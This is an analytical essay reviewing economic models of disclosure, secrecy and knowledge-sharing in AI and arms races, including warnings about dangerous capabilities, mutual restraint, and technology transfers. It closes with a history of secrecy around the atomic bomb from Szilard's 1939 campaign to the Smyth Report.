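Finding a danger may give a laboratory a good reason to disclose its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can prove it has found a dangerous capability and must decide whether to announce the finding. A warning lets others prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But advanced projects find such dangers more often, so a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research.

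The result depends on five quantities:

- q is the probability that a laboratory with evidence of a danger has made advanced progress.
- u is how sure of that progress the rival must be before speeding up is worth its while.
- b is what the laboratory gains by warning, including a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it and any reward from outside.
- K_H is what an advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up.
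- K_L is the smaller amount that a less advanced laboratory loses.

Preparing a warning also has a cost, which varies from case to case. The laboratory issues the warning if b is greater than this cost plus the loss it expects from the rival's response.

Let q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1 and b = 1.4. If the rival never reacted to warnings, advanced and less advanced laboratories would be equally willing to issue them. The rival would then be 60% sure that the sender was advanced, which is more than the 40% it needs, so it would start reacting. If it always reacted, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 to gain 1.4 and would keep quiet. Warnings would come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. The only stable outcome lies in between. Ding first works out b†, the gain from warning at which the rival would react every time:

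b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8

When b is below b†, the chance x that the rival speeds up after a warning is:

x = b / b† = 1.4 / 2.8 = 0.5

The rival therefore accelerates after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory expects to lose 1 by warning, so it warns only if preparing the warning costs less than 0.4. For a less advanced laboratory, the limit is 0.9. If preparation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, 10% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a danger issue a warning, compared with 22.5% of less advanced ones. Knowing this, the rival sees a 40% chance that any given warning comes from an advanced laboratory, which makes it indifferent between accelerating and carrying on as planned.

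Paying laboratories to report dangers also makes the rival more likely to accelerate after a warning. If a subsidy raises b from 1.4 to 2.1, laboratories issue 50% more warnings, and the share that set off an acceleration rises from 50% to 75%. The number of warnings that set off an acceleration therefore rises to 2.25 times what it was. The mix of advanced and less advanced senders stays the same, so a regulator who looked only at the published warnings would not notice the change.

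A confidential channel works better in this model. Suppose laboratories can also report to defenders without the rival finding out, and that such a report is worth 1.2 to the laboratories, compared with 1.4 for a public warning, because fewer defenders receive it. Some advanced laboratories would use this channel, and the rival would accelerate after only 10% of public warnings. Counting both channels, 30% of advanced laboratories and 32.5% of the others would report their findings. This is a good argument for controlled dissemination, provided that Ding is right to assume the channel does not leak.

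Ding also shows that voluntary warnings, even with no outside reward, lower the overall risk of an accident despite prompting rivals to speed up. This is because a laboratory that would itself suffer from the accident warns others only if the benefit of the resulting precautions outweighs the danger from a faster rival. The reduction in risk is no longer guaranteed if a faster race mostly endangers outsiders, because the laboratory does not count their losses.

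There is little evidence that rivals react in this way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Ding says that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed the release plans of its competitor OpenAI. The announcement also included test results, so competitors did not have to infer the model's strength from the warning. The Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, provides a clearer case. OpenAI says it began work on the problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. It was not responding to a safety warning, but the case shows how quickly a laboratory can respond to news of a rival's progress.

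### Hidden progress and mutual restraint

The models so far treat a race as a single decision, or as one move and one reply. Rivals that watch each other for years can also agree, openly or tacitly, to slow down, but each needs to know whether the other is slowing down too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop a technology. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

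The firms can protect themselves by moving only as fast as safety research does. Each is tempted to go faster, but the prospect that its rival will notice and race too deters it. However, the rival sees only what a firm has deployed, and laboratories often use new models internally for some time before releasing them. If this lag is L and safety research moves at a fraction g of top speed, a firm that switches to top speed builds a hidden lead of L × (1 − g) before anyone can respond. For example, if g is one half, a six-month lag hides a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

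The longest lag that restraint can survive depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by about 35% and cuts its rival's by about 22%. Suppose also that firms discount future profits at 10% a year and that safety moves at half the top speed. Under the model's formula, the longest tolerable lag is then about six months if running ahead carries a 3% risk of disaster each year, and about two and a half years if the risk is 5%. Below 2.5%, the danger is too small to deter the firms, so they race however short the lag is. They can sustain restraint whatever the lag if the risk is above 15%.

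Shortening the lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Whenever there is a lag, racing is also a stable outcome, because a firm that expects its rival to race has reason to race too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside firms to track unreleased models, and name the research organisation METR as one that could do it. The evaluators would need to report only a firm's progress, so its methods could stay secret.

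This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing a rival's capability usually adds to the danger. The results differ because teams that choose a safety level once can use this knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up, while firms that keep adjusting their speed can use it to detect cheating and respond. Openness about progress is therefore more useful to rivals that have some prospect of an agreement than to rivals that have none. In such an agreement, the leader could share knowledge in exchange for restraint.

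### People in a simulated race

All these results assume that players calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. It paired participants recruited online as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who went furthest won a prize of 100 units, which the two shared if they tied.

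A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, this raised the odds by about 80% for a player who was level with their opponent and whose own last choice had been Safe.

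Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis did not adjust for each player's first choice. It also did not hold after rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. If anything, players who were ahead were then slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

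The experiment cannot show whether secrecy helps, because every player could see the opponent's progress, last move and accumulated risk. A version that hid the opponent's position from some pairs would test the models more directly. The setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas in the models a disaster harms everyone. People might be more or less careful if their choices endangered others.

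### What the models leave out

In these models, know-how never passes from one competitor to another. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each side's capability at the start, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm advances only through its own work. The models therefore can't be used to compare the two effects of a disclosure that reveals both a method and a lead. For example, a scientific paper that discouraged a distant rival by showing how far behind it was might also teach that rival how to catch up.

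Emery-Xu and colleagues list several other gaps in their model. States do not choose what to reveal and cannot spy. Decisiveness is fixed and known to both sides, although it rose during the race for the atomic bomb. Every state is already competing, whereas most real states have never tried to build nuclear weapons. Secrecy could also affect whether a state enters a race, either by hiding one it might have joined or by leading it to suspect one that does not exist.

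Capabilities may also be impossible to make public in the way the models require. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of it are imprecise. Two governments with the same information could disagree about who is ahead, and might each enter a war expecting to win. A secret cyberattack could add to the confusion if one side did not know its systems had been compromised.

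The disaster in most of these models is an accident, so they leave out preventive attacks. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. In the models, a wide lead usually reduces the risk, because the leader can take precautions without falling behind and the laggard stops trying. But a government that discovers a rival's lead only after years of concealment may instead decide that it has little time left to act.

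## Can a leader share part of its knowledge with rivals safely?

A leader can try to slow a race by offering a rival some of its knowledge in return for a promise not to pursue the most dangerous applications, as the nuclear powers did in the Nonproliferation Treaty. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, worked out when two states racing to develop AI could make such a bargain with nobody to enforce it. The draft is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps to run them safely.

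### Trading knowledge for restraint

Each state in the model has a stock of discoveries, and the leader has a few more than the laggard. In every period a state can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. A discovery brings an income of *a* per period. If both states have it, they get *a*/2 each, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of *a*. Any new discovery may also be the breakthrough that ends the race. From then on the winner collects a benefit every period and the loser bears a cost.

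Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares one of its older ones with the laggard. Suppose the leader has ten discoveries and the laggard has eight. When the leader makes its eleventh, it shares the ninth, so the laggard is still two behind. The leader gains *a* from the new discovery and loses *a*/2 by sharing the old one, so each state's income rises by *a*/2. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If the leader fails to share, or if the laggard does any research, the deal ends permanently and both are free to race.

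Under the bargain, the laggard gets a growing income without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Accidents are also less frequent, because only one state does research and the discoveries it passes on have already been tried out. In Stafford and Trager's main example, where research costs a state 1 per period, the bargain cuts each state's expected accident losses from 0.5 to 0.25.

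Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead grows with each discovery until the laggard is too far behind to be worth paying. The laggard can foresee this and would do better to start racing just before the payments end. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier, and by the same logic neither side would agree to the deal at all. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the gap the same. The laggard's threat to resume racing never weakens, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

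Sharing has this advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. In other cases only cash works. Stafford and Trager also note that a cash deal is more robust to unexpected events, since a laggard that has fallen far behind can do less harm if it changes its mind than one that has received knowledge and could catch up.

The laggard also gives up a lot by accepting that it will lose. A government that expected the winner to dominate it permanently would probably refuse.

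### How far behind the laggard can be

In the model, a large lead is enough to prevent a race if ordinary discoveries bring in little income, because a laggard that far behind has no reason to do research, with or without a deal. If discoveries are more lucrative, the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is. In that case, a wider gap makes the laggard more willing to accept a deal, because it is unlikely to win, but makes the leader less willing to share, because it would probably win anyway.

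In the main example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The winner then gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is two behind, both sides accept the bargain. If it is three or more behind, the leader will not share.

Lower stakes do not help. If the loser of the race suffers a loss of only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal at any distance, but the leader has too little to fear from a race to offer one. Sharing also fails at any distance if ordinary discoveries are too profitable. But if the laggard's accidents would do enough damage, the leader shares even with a distant laggard to stop its research.

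These thresholds are illustrative, since nobody can measure a real lead as a number of discoveries. Stafford and Trager suggest a leader could instead share all its research up to a certain date. That would be easier to write into an agreement, though a year's lead may matter far more in one period than another.

### Checking that both sides comply

In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can do research in secret, although it cannot openly use the results. It still receives the leader's discoveries until an accident exposes the research. The temptation to cheat is sometimes strong enough to prevent a deal. But if the breakthrough is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or costly, the laggard does better to comply even though nobody is checking.

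In another version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader promises to share one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, but an honest leader may have nothing new to share when a transfer is due. If the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery each period and must share one every three periods, it will reach about 22% of its deadlines without a new one and have to give up part of its lead. Several such failures could close the gap, and the laggard could not tell bad luck from cheating. Stafford and Trager did not test a case in which both sides can hide their work.

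Agreements on dual-use technology face two verification problems. If the military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely. If the technology is also used throughout the armed forces and the economy, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear technology mostly has only the first problem, since an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

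Long-range missiles became easier to control once they looked different from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flight, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while large, liquid-fuelled space rockets still took off from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could tell them apart without inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits for missiles.

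In the 1970s satellites became more versatile, and the American and Soviet armed forces came to depend on them. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about American military systems. Relations between the superpowers were also getting worse, so it is hard to say how much the technology mattered, but the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

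AI probably has both problems. The same model can write commercial software or help to plan an attack, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to tell how it was being used might learn how to copy it. Stafford and Trager are more hopeful about detecting large violations, since a big secret project would have to hire people and buy equipment. They add that a little undetected cheating could even help by making the deal more attractive to the laggard without threatening the leader's victory. This is plausible only if a small project cannot make the breakthrough.

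### Sharing without a promise of restraint

A leader may gain from sharing knowledge even if the recipient promises nothing. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) modeled this possibility in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*. First, a leader decides whether to offer its dual-use technology to a laggard, which can accept or refuse. Then each country divides its resources between arms and consumer goods. If peace holds, each country consumes what it made. If they fight, all the consumer goods go into a common pool, and a country with 60% of the arms takes 60% of the goods.

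Let the leader's productivity be 1, the laggard's be t and the probability of peace be s. As long as the laggard can afford it, each country spends the same amount on arms:

(1 − s) × (1 + t) / 4

If this is more than t, the laggard spends everything it has on arms. When conflict is certain (s = 0), that happens if the laggard is less than a third as productive as the leader.

A transfer of technology affects the leader in two ways. The laggard can produce more goods, some of which the leader may capture, but both countries also spend more on arms. The model's formulas give these results when conflict is certain and the laggard can absorb the technology fully:

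| Laggard's productivity before the transfer | Leader's payoff if it withholds | Leader's payoff if it shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the leader's | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 12.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The leader withholds its technology if the laggard is less than one eighth as productive and shares it otherwise. A very poor laggard can build few arms, and a transfer would remove that limit. A laggard half as productive as the leader already has as many arms, so the extra goods it produces after a transfer outweigh the extra arms.

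If there is a 50% chance of peace, the threshold falls from 12.5% to about 5%. If conflict is certain and the laggard can reach only 60% of the leader's productivity even with the technology, the threshold rises to 22.5%. If the laggard can reach no more than a third, the leader never shares. Camacho and colleagues call the result a "low-technology trap", because the countries furthest behind are the most likely to be refused the technology.

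In both models, a leader may refuse to share with a distant laggard. In Stafford and Trager's model this is because the laggard is too weak to threaten it, whereas in Camacho and colleagues' model the transfer itself would create the threat. The models differ more about a close rival, with which Camacho and colleagues expect the leader to share, while in Stafford and Trager's example a close rival prefers to race. Camacho and colleagues' prediction depends on the leader being able to seize part of the laggard's output, which is easier to imagine in a dispute over oil or territory than in a war between nuclear powers. Their model also covers only one period, so it leaves out the possibility that a transfer helps the laggard make a later breakthrough.

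Sharing would be easier if a leader could separate civilian technology from military technology, but with dual-use technology this is often impossible. If a transfer raised only civilian output, the leader would always want to offer it, because the laggard would then move resources out of arms. The laggard might refuse, since it would arm less while the leader armed more.

Camacho and colleagues tested their predictions on patents that inventors from one country obtained in another between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of possible conflict. Where sanctions were in force between a technological leader and a laggard, each doubling of the gap was associated with about 6% fewer patents from the leader, other things being equal. Each doubling of the laggard's own patents, a rough measure of its ability to absorb technology, was associated with about 17% more patents from the leader.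 Both results fit the theory, but the second was not statistically significant under a stricter definition of leaders and laggards. Patents are also a poor measure of whether states share sensitive know-how. Companies file patents abroad mainly to protect their business there, the text is public, and the data do not distinguish dual-use technology from other technology.

### Sharing everything at once

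A leader that shares only part of its knowledge still has the rest to protect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considered full sharing, in which competing AI laboratories immediately publish every finding that makes their models more capable. Gan found that this would slow the laboratories to the pace they would choose if they coordinated.

In the model, three laboratories develop AI from the stage where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the stage where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them, which Gan takes to be AI escaping human control, destroys the value of all three. Slower development usually reduces the danger because it gives safety research more time to catch up.

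Gan calculated how much safer a month's delay must be for a laboratory to accept it. The measure is the cumulative hazard H, which gives the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H). When N laboratories race, each accepts a further month's delay only if it lowers H by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning the main commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The rest of the formula is what it gains by taking the prize from the others. With Gan's values, the threshold is:

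3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

If the laboratories followed a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would accept a delay that lowered the danger, H, by as little as r, or 0.0025. A racing laboratory would accept a delay only if it lowered H by 33 times as much.

Immediate publication removes both reasons for this difference. No laboratory can get ahead, so none can win a prize by hurrying. All three also build on the same findings, so when one speeds up, it brings the end date forward by a third as much as if all three had, and adds a third as much danger. Each laboratory therefore faces the same trade-off as the industry as a whole, and its threshold falls to r.

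| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow a common rule or publish everything at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the top row are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. The model also ignores income from customers during development, so it understates what laboratories would lose by nearly halting research.

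Gan's conclusion seems to contradict Bostrom's argument that openness is dangerous because it shrinks the leader's margin, but the two make different assumptions. Bostrom's developers differ in computing power and can still pull ahead, while Gan assumes that nobody can. Real publication would fall between these cases. Gan points out that delaying release gives the publisher a head start and that private research brings back the incentive to hurry. Laboratories that published almost everything might even end up in the worst position, close together but able to gain a small lead by cutting corners.

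Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings too. It also omits deliberate misuse, where open publication does the most harm. The laboratories could avoid some of that harm by sharing only with one another as licensed partners, but they would then have to keep their findings from leaking, and any competitor outside the group would still give them a reason to race.

### Sharing safety knowledge alone

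A leader can also share what makes a technology safer while withholding what makes it more powerful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Sharing knowledge that helps the laggard catch up could therefore lead to more use, a risk the leader may avoid by sharing only knowledge that prevents accidents.

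The United States faced this choice with permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. That December John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department lawyer, described the idea in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it. The United States kept the detailed designs secret. The Soviet Union later developed comparable controls.

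The speech was meant to show a rival that the locks were feasible. It could help a state that already had skilled weapons engineers, who needed only the idea. A less experienced state would need more help, which is harder to give because the more advanced locks are built deep into the weapon. An engineer who explains how to install one may reveal how American weapons work and may need to know how the recipient's weapons work.

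When China showed interest in the locks in the 1990s, the United States declined to share them. After the attacks of September 2001, it spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, paying for training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors, but again withheld the locks. American officials worried about revealing weapon designs and breaking the Nonproliferation Treaty. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Guards and detectors raised fewer concerns because they remain outside the weapon.

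Poor political relations can also interrupt exchanges about such equipment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, reports that China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago, but that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026. Such meetings can maintain professional contacts, but experts without official authority cannot agree to share anything secret.

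With AI, safety knowledge may also encourage developers to move faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive, as sharing results might, would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept their old pace. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between a quarter and a third of the benefit. Sharing safety knowledge is still clearly worthwhile in these results, although it reduces the risk much less than slowing down does.

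The same limit applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They promised internal safety controls, outside audits and regular meetings to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and contains no rule on speed. Gan estimated that increasing the share of computing power every laboratory uses for safety from 5% to 25% would lower the risk to about 54% if they kept racing, and to 4% if they also followed a common rule on speed. Gan's model does not account for the quality of the audits, so it cannot show what the accord will achieve.

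Some kinds of AI safety knowledge are probably easier to share with a rival than others. Both sides need to trust any method for checking compliance with an agreement, which gives them a reason to develop it together. Accident reports and general advice on testing are also easier to share, because they reveal little. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is riskier, because it may list the steps that matter and give a malicious developer something to train towards. Methods for making a model follow instructions reliably can also be awkward to share, because they make the model more useful to an army.

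Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and these institutes face a similar choice about what to tell one another. In Ding's model of safety warnings, laboratories could report dangers through a confidential channel without prompting their rivals to speed up. Institutes in allied countries might provide such a channel. A rival country's institute seems less likely to, because it answers to a government that might speed up its own programme after hearing the warning. An institute could still share a fix or a general description of the danger with a rival while withholding the test results that show how capable the model is.

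## Did secrecy about the atomic bomb delay other countries?

In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep uranium research from Nazi Germany, in the first large attempt to withhold basic science. Governments took over this effort during the war and continued it afterwards, sharing know-how with chosen allies and then ending the exchange. Secrecy probably led German researchers to pursue a slower way of building a reactor. It had less effect on the Soviet Union, which got much of the information the Americans withheld from spies, and on Britain, whose scientists had helped to make the first bombs.

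### Szilard's campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear explosives in 1933, before anyone knew of a reaction that could power one. In 1935 he suggested that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976). Leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind. They also disliked secrecy in science.

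The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 made a nuclear chain reaction a realistic prospect. When a neutron split a uranium nucleus, the pieces might release more neutrons, which could split more nuclei. Only two groups were running experiments to find out whether this happened, one at Columbia University in New York and one under Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work.

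By mid-March 1939 both groups had found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly accepted a majority vote for secrecy, and Columbia asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard and a few friends then proposed what amounted to controlled sharing. Journals would record the date of each submission, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists, a laboratory in Washington and the editor of *Physical Review* agreed to help. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that the plan would work.

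Joliot-Curie's group refused to withhold its results. It did not believe every laboratory would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees at Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose credit and also funding for work on nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that copies of unpublished papers circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. An American news service had reported that the Washington laboratory had seen neutrons from fission, so the French thought the secret was already out, but those neutrons were a side effect, too few to sustain a chain reaction.

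On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Weart believes that Szilard's scheme came "within an inch of success". Even if it had succeeded, it would probably only have delayed German interest, because German chemists had discovered fission and *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery, describes the prospect of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939. The French refusal only partly fits the unilateralist's curse. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the person who publishes is the one who expects the most good to come of it, but the French published largely because they expected others to do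 so. A firm promise from Fermi might have persuaded them to hold back, though Szilard's warning had not.

### The graphite measurement

Szilard had more success in keeping research secret in 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was very scarce. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured graphite and found that it absorbs hardly any neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side, and the result stayed secret.

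That spring Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This was plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. But in June, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection published the first step of the process. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used the outcry to set up a system in which journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

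Within weeks the system covered all American research on fission, without any law or government involvement. Authors could still wait a long time for credit. Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that the discoverers of plutonium submitted their results to *Physical Review* during the war, but the journal did not print them until 1946, with some details removed.

Fermi's unpublished measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs is the best evidence that this secrecy hindered anyone. German scientists made their own measurement, probably with a sample spoiled by impurities such as boron, and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbs too many neutrons. They had no other result to compare theirs with, and they turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Two members of the French group, who had escaped to Cambridge, made a similar mistake, but they were working with the Allies and could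 eventually compare their result with Fermi's.

The secret may not have prevented a German bomb, because a reactor was only one of two routes to a weapon and Germany never made the industrial effort that either required. The historian David Holloway, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), cites an estimate that the German project employed about 1,000 people. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked in 1942 what resources a bomb would need, the physicist Werner Heisenberg named a very small sum. Germany's failure also does not show that American secrecy held. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that German officials might have heard about the American work and not believed it, or not passed it on to the right people.

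### What Flerov inferred from missing papers

The review system left a visible gap in the journals. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet nuclear physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked for new foreign work on uranium and noticed that the once regular articles had disappeared. He concluded that other countries had classified the subject because they were building a bomb. The missing papers thus suggested that a bomb was feasible. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists, to the government's science representative, Sergei Kaftanov, and to Stalin.

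There is little evidence that these letters started the Soviet programme, as popular accounts often claim. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* relies on Kaftanov's recollection, published in 1985, that they were one of the essential factors. By then Moscow also had much better information from a Soviet agent in London, who had passed on the report of Britain's MAUD Committee in the autumn of 1941. The committee had found that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and could be ready in two or three years. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and nobody acted on the report. Holloway connects Stalin's order of September 1942, which restarted uranium research, with reports of German work. Flerov's letters may have helped, but they were not the only prompt.

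Earlier publications had already given Soviet physicists useful technical information. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, published, after some hesitation, a method for calculating critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosion. Two physicists in Leningrad used it to estimate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions easily. In February 1941 another Soviet scientist, V. A. Maslov, wrote to the defence commissar urging military research on uranium and citing recent papers, most of them foreign. Flerov could infer from the later silence that others were working on a bomb, but not how to build one. Censorship that starts late therefore has two problems. The important papers are already in libraries, and readers can easily notice that similar papers have stopped appearing.

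### Britain inside and outside the club

The British shared the MAUD report with the Americans in the summer of 1941. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that this was the turning point for the American programme, more than Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about uranium. American officials had thought a bomb was probably too difficult to attempt, but a British visitor changed the mind of Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research and had the authority to expand the project.

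In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, under which the two countries would share their work on the bomb and neither would pass information to anyone else without the other's consent. British scientists then joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who was already spying for the Soviet Union. This is the risk in the n-holder model, where every licensed partner is another possible source of leaks. But keeping the British out would not have kept the secret, because other wartime spies at Los Alamos, including Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were American. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that the laboratory's security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail but did not catch any of the spies.

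Most officials who ran this secrecy expected to relax it after the war, but it became permanent, as Wilson (2021) describes in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*. Early in 1946, while Congress was drafting a law on atomic energy, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Without that leak, the law might never have included "restricted data", a special category of secrecy for nuclear information.

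The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the exchange with Britain. Few members of Congress knew that they were overriding a promise to an ally, because the Quebec Agreement was secret too. In January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952. By then Britain had also lost access to American work on the hydrogen bomb. It developed its own separately and tested it successfully in 1957.

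In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could share weapons information with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed an agreement that July. Earlier sharing might have saved Britain years of work. The progress requirement also gave other allies a reason to develop their own weapons, so that they could qualify for American help.

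The cut-off came too late to test how well secrecy works against a country starting from nothing, because Penney and other returning scientists had already brought tacit knowledge back to Britain. Even if the exchange had continued, Britain might have wanted its own bomb for prestige or because it doubted that the United States would always defend it. Canada, which the act also shut out, chose not to build one.

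### What the Smyth Report released

The United States published a large amount of information about the bomb on 12 August 1945, three days after dropping the second one. In 1944 Groves had asked the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write a history of the project. The resulting Smyth Report described the secret sites, the physics of fission and the methods of producing bomb material.

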